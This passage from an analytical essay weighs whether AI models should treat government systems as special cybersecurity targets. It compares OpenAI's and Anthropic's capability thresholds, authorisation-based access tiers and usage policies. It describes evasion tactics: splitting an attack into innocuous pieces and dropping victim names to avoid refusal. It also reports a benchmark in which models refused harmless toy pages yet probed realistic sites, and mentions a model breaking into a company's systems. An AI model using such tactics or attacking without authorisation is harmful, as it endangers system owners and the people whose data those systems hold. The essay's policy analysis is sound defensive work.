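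OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, with no human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. When the current version of the Preparedness Framework appeared in 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical the following year.

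OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In separate tests by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both sets of tests show that Astra is a large advance, but they give different impressions of how well it copes with the best defences.

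A capability threshold determines how strong a model's safeguards must be, regardless of whom its users might attack. The same request can therefore deserve different treatment from different models. A model that cannot write a working exploit gives an attacker little help by trying, but the developer of a model that can write one in minutes has to take the request seriously.

The target still affects which harms OpenAI plans for. Its catastrophic scenarios for Astra are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure or the computers that control industrial machinery, and an intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences. These scenarios depend on how far an attack spreads, what the target does and how much financial damage results. Public bodies could be victims in all of them, but none requires the target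 to be government-owned.

OpenAI is changing the framework. In August 2026, after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a broader approach. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security during training and deployment, and none of them singles out a class of victims for special protection. OpenAI still used the existing thresholds when it released Astra in September.

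These safeguards greatly affect requests like the file-transfer exploit. In tests of useful defensive work, Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, a form of OpenAI's verified access, it completed 92%. OpenAI therefore uses capability to decide what to restrict, then uses information about the user to restore much of the restricted help to defenders.

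OpenAI has since released a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, for finding and confirming exploitable flaws. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first.

### Safe completions

OpenAI also trains its models to judge the safety of their answers. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that the models behind ChatGPT traditionally learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's intent. This works when the user states a harmful purpose, but it is unreliable when intent is unclear. It works especially badly for cybersecurity, because a general answer can be safe even when a detailed one would help an attacker.

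Their alternative, safe completion, trains a model to give as much help as it safely can. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person may be preparing a celebration, doing a school project or building a bomb. Under the older method, the model had to decide which was most likely. With safe completion, it can focus on which details would be dangerous if misused.

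For the benefits portal, a safe completion might explain common flaws in such sites and how to fix them, without giving code to attack this one. For the file-transfer product, it might cover detection and patching. In both cases, the model can decide how much detail is suitable without guessing the user's motives.

OpenAI still measures safe completions for Astra, checking whether answers and actions, including the steps an agent takes before its final reply, comply with OpenAI's safety policies. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refuses fewer harmless ones. The hardest test conversations came from cases that earlier models had handled poorly, so the scores do not measure how often Astra makes mistakes in ordinary use.

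OpenAI still considers intent, and in practice it combines judgments about the answer with evidence about the person. In its self-harm and violence tests, it checks whether Astra detects signs of danger that emerge gradually over a conversation. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, Astra refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests that it would normally allow.

### A named victim as evidence

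The main objection to a neutral policy is that it ignores the evidence of intent that a named victim provides. A student might ask how a type of login page can fail, but somebody who asks this about one county's login page may have a reason to attack that county.

The value of this evidence depends on how much more often attackers name a victim than honest users do. Call that ratio r. If p is the chance of malice before the model sees the name, the chance afterwards is

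rp/(rp + 1 − p).

If p is 1%, a ratio of 10 raises the chance of malice to 9.2%, while a ratio of 2 raises it only to 2%. If honest users are twice as likely as attackers to name the victim, the ratio is 0.5 and the chance falls to 0.5%. In the previous section's example of an ordinary company, the model should refuse when the chance of malice is above 4.8%, so only the ratio of 10 would change its decision.

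Linder and colleagues propose a similar measurement as a future addition, suggesting that the ratio of offensive to defensive use may matter more than how often honest people make a request. If developers measured that ratio and found that attackers were much more likely to name public bodies, they would have an empirical reason to add caution to a capability-based policy. If they found that the people who name a county's portal are mostly its own staff, they would have reason to help more.

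Attackers can also change the ratio by changing their wording. Suppose that 10% of attackers and 1% of honest users name a public body, so r is 10. Once attackers learn that the name leads to refusal, most will leave it out. If only 0.5% of them still include it, r falls to 0.5, and the name becomes weak evidence that the user is honest. A rule that still treated the name as suspicious would mostly burden honest users.

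A stated purpose is different from a name. If someone asks for flaws in the portal "so I can redirect other people's payments", the model has very strong evidence of malice. Ignoring it would be a serious mistake, even though ignoring intent is a sound way to rate a request's technical danger. Linder and colleagues say a model cannot reliably infer intent from a request alone, but they leave room for using more context.

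The sensible compromise is to treat admissions of harmful intent differently from assurances of good intent. An attacker gains nothing by confessing to a planned theft, so a confession is usually believable, whereas anyone can claim to be a security tester. A model can therefore limit how much it helps a stranger based on the content of the request, and give less help if the stranger admits to a harmful purpose. An unsupported claim of good intentions should not raise the limit. Under this version of the neutral policy, a model gives far more weight to a threat against a public body than to the mere mention of one, which matters little.

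### Requests in pieces

Even with better ratings, an attacker can split an operation into pieces that look harmless. Someone breaking into the portal might ask for help with an error message, then for a script to test a form, then for a way to sort the records that come back.

An attacker can get help with a harmful operation by splitting it into smaller requests, because the threshold for refusing each one is higher. Suppose the whole operation would do 100 units of damage and an honest requester would gain 1 unit from the help. The model should refuse if the chance of malice exceeds about 1%. If the attacker splits the operation into ten requests, each contributing 10 units of damage and offering an honest requester 1 unit of benefit, the threshold for each request rises to 1/11, or about 9%. A model that puts the chance of malice at 5% would then refuse the whole operation but help with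 all ten parts.

Linder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where requests that seemed minor on their own could add up to a serious attack. They call their framework necessary but not sufficient, and say developers also need controls that consider a user's history and the combined effect of several requests. OpenAI likewise assesses Astra's risks across whole operations, because a user can spread permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and tools.

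A refusal rule that considers the target has the same weakness, since the attacker can leave the county's name out of most of the pieces. But when the name does appear, it could help a developer connect the pieces. If one account sends ten minor requests over a week and several mention the same county, a reviewer has a reason to read them together.

Linder and colleagues' ratings also do not separate advice from action, so explaining how to test a website and actually testing it can receive the same labels. They suggest adding the distinction, which matters more as models act for their users. Advice on testing websites can apply to many sites, but an agent that scans the live benefits portal is acting on one particular system, whose owner may not have agreed. The technical content of the scan does not show whether they have. OpenAI lists acting against a live third-party system without explicit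 authorisation from a trusted user among the harmful things Astra might do on its own initiative.

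## The case for judging by authorisation, and what developers' rules say now

When a county orders a scan of its benefits portal, the scan can look exactly like one run by a thief. Supporters of the third view conclude that the owner's permission separates a test from an attack, however important the target or dangerous the technique. On this view, a developer should find out who is asking and whether the owner has agreed.

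Permission also changes how much harm the work is likely to do. A county that orders a test can choose a quiet night, back up its records and have staff ready to restore the portal if something breaks. It then receives a list of flaws to fix. When a thief breaks in, the county gets no warning and isn't told which flaws the thief found.

Owners hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers write exploits, take over accounts and move from machine to machine, as criminals do. When Anthropic explained the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, it said the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Anthropic still planned to block such work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to restrict the work to people it could trust.

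The criminal statutes described earlier also depend on authorisation, because someone who has the owner's permission to enter a computer, and stays within the limits of that permission, has not broken into it.

This view gives clear answers to three of the four example requests. A model should help the county's security officer, or a firm the county has hired, find flaws in the benefits portal, but turn away strangers. Nobody needs special permission to check a city's public web pages for barriers to disabled visitors, or to download contracts that a ministry has published. The file-transfer exploit is harder to judge because thousands of organisations run the product and no single owner can give permission for all of them.

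### What a check on the requester is worth

Knowing who has permission mainly affects p, the chance that the person asking is malicious. Suppose 1,000 strangers want help breaking into the portal and 30 of them are malicious. As in the earlier example of a public body, each honest person gains 1 unit and each attacker does 100 units of damage. Helping everyone yields 970 − 3,000 = −2,030 units, and refusing everyone yields zero.

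Suppose the developer first runs a check that passes 90% of honest people and 5% of malicious ones. On average, 873 honest people and 1.5 malicious people get through. Helping them yields 873 − 150 = 723 units. About 0.17% of this group is malicious, well below the 1% threshold, so checking is much better than either helping or refusing everyone.

A claim of permission typed into a chat leaves p at 3% if attackers are as willing as honest testers to make one.

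The same check would be too weak for a more dangerous target. If an attack on a power grid would do 2,000 units of damage, helping the people who passed would yield a net 873 − 3,000 = −2,127 units. Helping them would break even only if the check stopped all but about one in seventy malicious applicants. A developer that judges by authorisation therefore still has a reason to consider the target, because some targets require stronger proof.

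### Anthropic's usage policy

The current version of Anthropic's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude, took effect on 12 November 2026. Two of its sections deal with attacks on computer systems.

In the section of its rules on critical infrastructure, Anthropic forbids users to disrupt or destroy systems such as power grids, transport, water treatment plants, telecommunications, emergency services and medical devices. It also forbids any interference with military bases, and unauthorised access to critical systems such as those used in elections, healthcare and finance.

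That section does not mention government systems as a class. It covers military bases, elections and emergency services, which governments own or mostly run, but it doesn't mention tax offices, courts, benefit agencies or town halls. The words "such as" leave Anthropic some room to count a benefits system as critical, but little if any to count a library catalogue.

The other section protects all computer systems equally, whether they belong to a tax office or a shoe shop. Without authorisation, users may not look for flaws, break in, get around a login or install monitoring tools. They also may not build malware or launch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops working.

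This general section allows security research and testing in four situations, provided the work is lawful:

- The user owns or operates the system.
- The system's owner has authorised the work.
- The work falls within an authorised bug bounty programme, in which an owner pays outsiders to report flaws.
- The work falls within a vulnerability disclosure policy, an owner's public statement of what outsiders may test and how to report what they find.

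Bug bounties and disclosure policies give strangers standing permission to test systems, and they are easier to check than a letter. If the county publishes a disclosure policy on its own website, a model that can browse the web can check whether the portal is in scope. The policy shows that the owner has agreed to some kinds of testing, but not that the person asking will follow its rules.

Anthropic attached these exceptions only to the general section. In the infrastructure section, the ban on access covers only unauthorised access, but the ban on disruption has no such condition. Read literally, the disruption ban would stop a water company from using Claude to shut down part of its own plant in an exercise the company itself had approved.

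### How the list of protected systems has changed

Anthropic's June 2024 policy already had a section on critical infrastructure. The policy put its general ban on hacking among its privacy rules and stated no exception for authorised testing. One of those rules prohibited violating the security or availability of any network or device, which a cautious reader could have taken to include a penetration test that the owner had paid for.

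Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a separate section on attacks against computers and networks, effective that September. Anthropic said the growing abilities of AI agents had created new risks, and that it still supported looking for security flaws with the system owner's consent.

The infrastructure list changed again in 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks companies' terms, preserves the wording that applied in April. The table compares that wording with the versions before and after.

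| | June 2024 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems users may not disrupt | Power, water, telecommunications, air traffic control | Adds medical devices | Adds emergency services and widens air traffic control to transport |
| Systems users may not enter without authorisation | Voting machines, healthcare databases, financial markets | No change | Election, healthcare and financial systems |
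| Military bases | No interference | No change | No change |

According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the latest changes clarify existing rules. The new wording still makes a practical difference. For example, a voter register is clearly part of an election system, although it is not a voting machine.

All of these additions are functions. Anthropic has made the list longer and broader over more than two years of revisions without adding public ownership as a reason for protection. Its approach is close to the functional version of extra caution described earlier.

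### Forged documents and messages to officials

Some of the policy's other rules protect public bodies from deception. Anthropic forbids users from making or trading falsified documents, including identity cards, licences and government documents. The same rule covers currency and private employment records, so it treats a forged permit no more strictly than a forged payslip.

Another rule bans mass automated calls or messages to voters or public officials if the sender hides that a machine produced them. Under this rule, a residents' association can use Claude to draft an open letter to the council, but not to send 5,000 emails that appear to come from 5,000 residents, because those would give officials a false picture of public opinion. A related rule forbids hiding who is paying for a message meant to influence officials.

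Anthropic's 2024 rule was much broader, banning the use of Claude to lobby officials at all, even openly and honestly. Anthropic dropped the ban in 2025 after users said it was getting in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rule depends on whether the sender is deceiving the official, rather than on the recipient being an official, so it forbids a flood of fake emails but allows an honest letter.

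Anthropic comes closest to naming government as a protected class in its rules for AI agents. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* tells users not to spam "government services, emergency systems, or crisis helplines". The ban makes sense for all three, because people in need can't get through when junk messages take up the staff's time. But the ban is on spam, so it gives no reason to refuse an ordinary question about a government website.

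### Three tiers of access to Claude

A usage policy can require permission, but safeguard classifiers have to act before anyone has proved it. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware and sabotage of physical equipment, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, which they should also block for ordinary users.
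- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, which they often allow but block fairly frequently as a margin of safety.
- **Benign use**, such as fixing known flaws and analysing logs, which they should allow.

Most entries in the high-risk group describe techniques, but three describe targets: industrial control systems, the core of the telephone network, and financial infrastructure such as the systems banks use to pay each other. Anthropic excluded web scraping from the scope of these classifiers, so a script that downloads a ministry's contracts should not trigger them.

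The Cyber Verification Program relaxes some of these blocks for people Anthropic has checked. It had a single level of access in July 2026 and has had three tiers since Anthropic revised it in October.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Testing critical infrastructure, researching the most severe techniques |
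| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Time to a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | No set time |

Individuals applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and organisations must confirm that they protect their accounts properly. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login.

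The county's security officer could therefore get Defense Access for the county fairly quickly and use Claude to confirm that a suspected flaw in the portal is real. For Claude's help with a full simulated attack, the county would need Red Team Access. A government red team, meaning staff who attack their own side's systems to improve them, must give its name, its leader and its rough size. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide one piece of evidence of skill, which can be recognised security certificates, published work or a test report with the sensitive parts removed.

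A company with its own red team must also prove that it has a security programme, for example with an international security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. Anthropic doesn't ask government teams for this, so public bodies face slightly lighter requirements as users, even though the policy gives them no special status as targets.

The easier route helps only public bodies that have a red team. A small county will usually have to hire a testing firm, which must apply in its own name and then get a second approval to work for customers. Anthropic aims to decide on the second approval in about a week. Customers may see only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed.

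### Why a power grid needs its own tier

Specialized Access is for authorised tests of systems such as power grids, flight operations and transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they have permission to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Most organisations that run critical infrastructure don't need this tier, because they mainly defend their systems and can do that with Defense Access.

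The three tiers rank requests by capability and by target. Red Team differs from Defense mostly in capability, because the user moves from confirming flaws to building attacks. Specialized differs from Red Team largely in the target. A firm with Red Team Access can use Claude in an authorised test of a shop's network, but may need a further review for an equivalent test of a power grid. Anthropic's system is therefore based on authorisation but also takes the target into account.

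There is a good argument for this extra step, although Anthropic doesn't spell it out. A shop that agrees to a test suffers most of the harm if the test goes wrong, but when a grid operator agrees to one, its customers could lose their heating, and nobody has asked them. The owner's permission is weaker protection when most of the possible victims are other people, so it is reasonable for somebody outside the company to review the plan.

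The same argument could apply to the benefits portal, because claimants would suffer if a test damaged their records. But the county can limit that risk by testing a copy, and an error would be unlikely to kill anyone. Red Team Access seems adequate for the portal. The programme's description doesn't suggest that a tax office or a court would need more just because the state owns it.

Unlike the red category that Jones and colleagues proposed, this arrangement gives a qualified operator a way through, though a slow one.

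The US government had already been involved in deciding who could use Anthropic's most capable security models. DW reported in 2026 that the government had authorised Anthropic to release Claude Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions. Earlier in October, Anthropic said it was working with the government to make more organisations in the United States and abroad eligible for Specialized Access.

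In every tier, even when a user has permission, Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data, along with any request in which the user states a malicious intent. Some of these bans also rule out legitimate work, since companies sometimes pay for a controlled flood of traffic to test whether their websites can cope.

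An organisation can also fail the review because of its customers. In the earlier October text, Anthropic said it was more cautious about applicants that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, because such applicants are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. It also considered whether anyone could force an applicant to hand over access.

### Trusted Access and Daybreak

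OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in early 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was adding tiers that gave users more powerful abilities as they proved more about themselves. Anthropic was then limiting its strongest model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations, so OpenAI's approach was more open.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as reviewing code and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI trained specially for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

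OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login or linking several flaws into one attack. Its general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Daybreak Red. For the most attack-focused work, the main boundary is therefore between Blue and Red, since Blue is hardly different from having no special access.

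Both tiers require permission. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems that users own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test. Its *Cyber Abuse Policy* also prohibits dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or "in excess of granted authorization". A tester with permission to examine the benefits portal would exceed that authorisation by moving on to the county's payroll. An employee who had every necessary permission but planned to sell the records would still break the policy because of the malicious intent.

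OpenAI's legal terms also give approved organisations a financial reason to supervise their staff. If somebody breaks the rules using an organisation's approved account and a third party makes a claim, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs. Government bodies are exempt if the law prevents them from accepting such a term.

OpenAI's rules have tightened since August, when it said that approved individuals could have Blue or Red. It now takes applications for Red only from organisations, though a few individuals have it as an exception. Blue has also become less useful with the newest models. The previous section described GPT-6 Astra's results with Blue, but that model now keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users unless their organisation also has Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself. Blue users can still get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models.

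### OpenAI's route for governments

In April 2026 OpenAI promised to extend Trusted Access to defenders at every level of government. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* lists emergency management, public health and benefits delivery among the work OpenAI had in mind. The county's portal would fit that description well.

OpenAI has a separate form for government applicants and sets extra terms for those it accepts into Government Trusted Access for Cyber. They and their contractors may use this access only for lawful defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government's own systems, or infrastructure that a government has designated for protection. The terms rule out offensive operations, so a state can't use this access to break into someone else's computers, even on its own authority.

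OpenAI has also committed $1 billion over six months to subsidise Daybreak for essential services, including state and local governments, infrastructure operators and community banks. It has separately offered free licences for its models to American governments at all levels, with extra support for their security staff.

These offers address the same weak defences that supporters of extra caution cite. OpenAI's approach is to give better tools to the people defending a poorly protected county's systems. Refusing requests because of their target might hinder some attackers, but it wouldn't fix the weaknesses in those systems.

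Anthropic and OpenAI now have similar rules on permission but treat targets differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic condition for security testing | Ownership or authorisation | Ownership or authorisation |
| Targets that require a higher tier | Critical infrastructure, for authorised attack testing | Daybreak tiers name none |
| Highest tier open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue, with a few exceptions |
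| Government applicants | Separate evidence list for red teams | Separate application and terms |
| Outside review | US government takes part in reviewing the top tier | None stated in the Daybreak rules |

The companies' guidance to their models fits this approach. Anthropic has an absolute ban on its models giving serious help with attacks on critical infrastructure. The ban is compatible with Specialized Access only if an authorised test doesn't count as an attack, so it also depends on permission. Under the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's models shouldn't screen users by asking about their intent. Daybreak makes that rule easier to follow because OpenAI can check the user before the conversation starts.

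### What the programmes can and cannot verify

The access programmes check identity documents, company registers and professional accreditations, which are harder to fake than a letter of permission that a user shows a model.

These records establish who somebody is and what work they usually do, but not that the owner of a particular system has agreed to a particular test. As assurance of the owner's agreement, Anthropic accepts a red team's confirmation that it always gets approval first, and OpenAI relies on legal undertakings. An approved tester could still use Claude against a former employer, and both companies depend on monitoring to notice such misuse. OpenAI states on its application form that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

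A developer could ask for proof that each test is authorised. The system's owner might confirm the dates and systems covered through an account the developer has already verified, and the model would help only within those limits. This would come much closer to judging by authorisation. It would also slow down urgent work and give the developer a detailed list of who was testing whom, which some public bodies would be unwilling to share.

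Ownership can be unclear as well. Suppose a contractor runs the benefits portal on rented servers, with software from another company. The county may be able to authorise a test of the pages it controls, but testing the servers probably requires the contractor's permission, and the hosting company may have its own rules. A county official could honestly claim to have permission and be wrong. Public-sector systems often involve contractors, so this problem will be common.

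Verified accounts also become worth stealing, because a criminal who takes one over gets the relaxed safeguards without passing any check. This is a good reason for developers' strict account rules. Anthropic requires background checks and company-controlled devices for Red Team Access, and OpenAI made hardware security keys compulsory for individual Daybreak accounts from September 2026.

### Permission and portable exploits

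The exploit for the file-transfer product poses a deeper problem because a tester can install the product on a home computer and truthfully say they own the system. Anthropic's usage policy permits lawful testing on a system the user owns.

An exploit developed for an authorised test can also work on systems the tester has no permission to attack. A neutral policy takes account of that wider damage, and in practice so do Anthropic and OpenAI. Both keep exploit development in their higher tiers, so a user can't unlock it just by owning the test machine. Their programmes therefore combine the second and third views, and how much proof a user must provide depends on the capability they want to use.

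For a fault that exists only in the county's portal, authorisation works much better, because the county can decide who should look for it.

### Individuals with permission

The strongest complaint about these programmes comes from people who have permission but no organisation. Suppose the county publishes a disclosure policy that invites anyone to test its portal. An independent researcher who follows it complies with Anthropic's usage policy, yet can't apply for Red Team Access. A large testing firm can apply, even though Anthropic hasn't seen a contract for each of its future tests. The researcher may have better evidence of permission than the firm does.

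Defense Access softens this, since Anthropic expressly opens it to bug bounty hunters and lets them use it to confirm flaws, but it doesn't cover penetration testing or exploit development. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that even established security teams have struggled with refusals.

The developers have a reasonable defence, because an identity card proves a person's name but not their occupation. If a weaker check on individuals let through 30% of the malicious people among the same 1,000 applicants, it would pass 9 attackers along with the 873 honest people. If each attacker could do 100 units of damage, helping everyone who passed would yield 873 − 900 = −27 units, so the developer would do slightly better to refuse them all. The applicants would be just as honest as before, but the check would catch fewer of the attackers.

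That defence depends on each attacker being able to do a lot of damage. If each could do only 20 units of damage, the result would be 873 − 180 = +693, and excluding individuals would prevent a lot of useful work. Broad exclusion is therefore easier to justify for exploits that work against many organisations than for tests of one small website. For the portal, a developer could accept the county's published disclosure policy as proof of permission, limit help to the systems the policy covers and require the researcher to report any flaws to the county.

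## Can a model tell who the target is?

A rule that gives public bodies extra protection works only if a model can recognise them. In a chat, the model sees what the user types, pastes or uploads. An agent can also visit a system and read its responses. Most requests contain some clue about who owns the system, but the clues are often weakest for small local bodies, which have the most to gain from the rule.

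### Clues about the owner

The simplest clue to the target is a name in the request. Names can mislead, though. Federal Express is a private company, for example, and the City of London Corporation is a local authority. A request can also name a public body that isn't the target, as when a company wants help securing the software it uses to send returns to the tax office.

A web address seems more reliable. In the United States only government bodies can register a .gov address, so having one is good evidence of a public owner, but lacking one is poor evidence of a private owner. Federal law requires federal agencies to use .gov or .mil, according to JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology, but for local governments a .gov address is only one recommended use of a federal grant. NASCIO complained in *Continued Adoption of DotGov Domain is Essential* (2024) that less than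 10% of local governments had registered, nearly twenty years after they became eligible. Route Fifty counted more than 9,600 government organisations on .gov in *States, localities should transition to the .gov domain 'hard stop'* (2023), with thousands of state, local and tribal agencies still outside it. Moving to .gov is hard for a small town, and CyberOhio (2026) names the transfer of existing email as a particular obstacle.

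A model that relied on the .gov ending would recognise nearly every federal agency but miss many of the towns with no security staff.

Contractors make addresses even less informative. The live services that Jones and colleagues used in their tests included two public-sector systems whose addresses don't end in .gov or .mil. The Massachusetts water authority's page for permit payments was on a payment company's domain, and a search for doctors under TRICARE, the American military's health scheme, was on a contractor's.

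Pasted code often doesn't name its owner. A function that checks a claimant's date of birth before showing a payment could belong to a county's benefits portal or to an insurance company, and both may have built it from the same free components. Any name that does appear may be out of date, because a software firm can reuse code it first wrote for a government customer and leave the old comments in place.

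Documents usually reveal more about the target. A contract or network diagram tends to name the organisation it belongs to, and someone who wants a forged permit has to tell the model which office issues the real ones. But honest people have the same documents. A resident who uploads a county form for help filling it in shows the model the same letterhead and reference numbers as a forger would.

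An agent can collect further clues from the system, such as page titles, legal notices and the site's security certificate. Many certificates confirm only that the holder controls a web address, without naming the organisation behind it. If a cloud company hosts the site, the technical details may identify that company rather than the government body that runs the site.

People can also falsify any of these clues.

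### One flaw, thousands of victims

Someone can ask for the file-transfer exploit without naming a victim, and the 2023 attacks on MOVEit users show why the victims are hard to predict.

Progress Software sells MOVEit to companies and government bodies. When a criminal group began exploiting a flaw in the software, CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint advisory with the FBI, predicted widespread exploitation "in both private and public networks". TechTarget reported that CISA's director called the attacks largely opportunistic and said the group was taking whatever files MOVEit held at the time of the break-in. SecurityWeek's list of the largest victims includes both public bodies, such as Louisiana's motor vehicle office and France's employment service, and private insurers and pension consultants.

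The attackers themselves may not know whose data they will get. CISA and the FBI describe an earlier campaign in which the same group attacked another file-transfer product and claimed to have stolen data from about 130 victims in ten days. It sent ransom demands over the following weeks, as it worked through the stolen files.

Even a perfect list of the servers that the MOVEit attackers broke into would have missed most of the victims. Cybersecurity Dive found that the attackers directly compromised at least 100 of the more than 2,700 organisations that lost data. About 84% of the known victims lost data through an outside vendor. Colorado State University didn't use MOVEit directly, but six of its vendors exposed its data. A break-in at PBI Research Services, a private company, exposed the data of about 769,000 members of California's public employee pension system.

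A similar attack affected Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people. CMS (2023), the agency that runs it, reported that the attackers had reached a MOVEit server on the corporate network of Maximus, a contractor that handles Medicare appeals. They may have copied Social Security numbers and medical histories, but the investigation found no sign that they had entered the agency's own systems. CMS (2024) later reported that the same flaw had affected a second Medicare contractor.

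Suppose someone had asked a model for the MOVEit exploit in May 2023 and even named Maximus as the target. A careful search would have shown a private company running a commercial product on its own network. The model could have identified the owner correctly without detecting that the server held Medicare records.

When governments and companies use the same software, teaching a model to recognise agencies adds little to a neutral policy, which restricts the exploit whoever the victim is. Supporters of extra caution could get the same result by treating every widely used product as a government target, but this would hardly distinguish public targets from private ones, because governments buy most of the software that large companies buy.

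### Toy pages and realistic sites

When a request does have a particular target, models can still respond to the wrong clues. Jones and colleagues gave eight models 29 web-security tasks tied to government, healthcare, power and transport sites. In 20 tasks, they had created a flaw for the model to find. In the other nine, they told the models to look around a live website and write a plan for testing one feature, but not to attack anything.

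The 20 tasks came in two versions. In the toy version, the model saw a bare page with a flaw and no logo, menu or other content. The page was harmless and belonged to nobody, but the researchers displayed it under the real address of a public service. In the realistic version, the flaw was part of a convincing website with the organisation's design and content. Each model attempted both versions of each task five times, for 100 runs per version.

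| Model | Refused toy pages | Refused realistic sites | Refused to plan a test of live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | At most 5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | At most 5% | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | At most 5% | 4% |

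Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to test any of the harmless toy pages and agreed to test all of the realistic sites, the reverse of what it should have done. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of requests to test the realistic sites. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most useful on the toy pages, but Jones and colleagues attribute this to a general reluctance to refuse, not to skill in telling real sites from fake ones.

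The wording of the requests explains some of the difference. For the toy pages, the researchers told the model to exploit any flaw as fully as possible. For the realistic sites, they described a limited security assessment and listed what the model could test. A model might reasonably find the second request more acceptable, so the fall from 100% to 0% doesn't measure the effect of the website alone.

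Jones and colleagues wanted a model to examine the realistic site, recognise that it was in real use and then refuse. Models did all three in only 18 of the 800 runs. GPT-5.2 accounted for 13 of these, but it refused another 49 times without recognising that the site was in real use, so even the most cautious model mostly judged by the request. Jones and colleagues assume that a model should always refuse to test such sites. Someone who thinks it should help authorised testers would not call all of the other 782 runs failures.

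On the live sites, six of the eight models never refused. Yet when the researchers later showed each model its first view of the site and asked whether it looked like a real service or a test, the models recognised the live sites as real between 44% and 98% of the time. Helping was easier to defend here because writing a plan is less serious than carrying out an attack, and the instructions required the model to stop for approval. Jones and colleagues reply that a person or a less careful model could carry out the plan.

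Newer models have replaced these eight. Some later tests, described below, measure whether newer agents respect the limits of a task, a related problem.

### When public targets are rare

A better detector would still make many mistakes, because most security requests have nothing to do with public bodies. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 security requests. Of these, 500 concern public bodies, and 10 of the 500 are malicious. The developer's detector flags 90% of the requests that concern public bodies (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95% of the rest (its specificity).

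The detector flags 450 of the 500 requests about public bodies. It also flags 475 (5%) of the other 9,500, so more than half of its 925 flags are on requests that aren't about public bodies. For simplicity, the example in the table includes no attacks on other targets.

| Request | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body, flagged | 9 | 441 | 450 |
| Public body, missed | 1 | 49 | 50 |
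| Other target, flagged | 0 | 475 | 475 |
| Other target, not flagged | 0 | 9,025 | 9,025 |

The detector catches 9 of the 10 malicious requests, which sounds impressive. But 916 of the 925 people it flags are honest.

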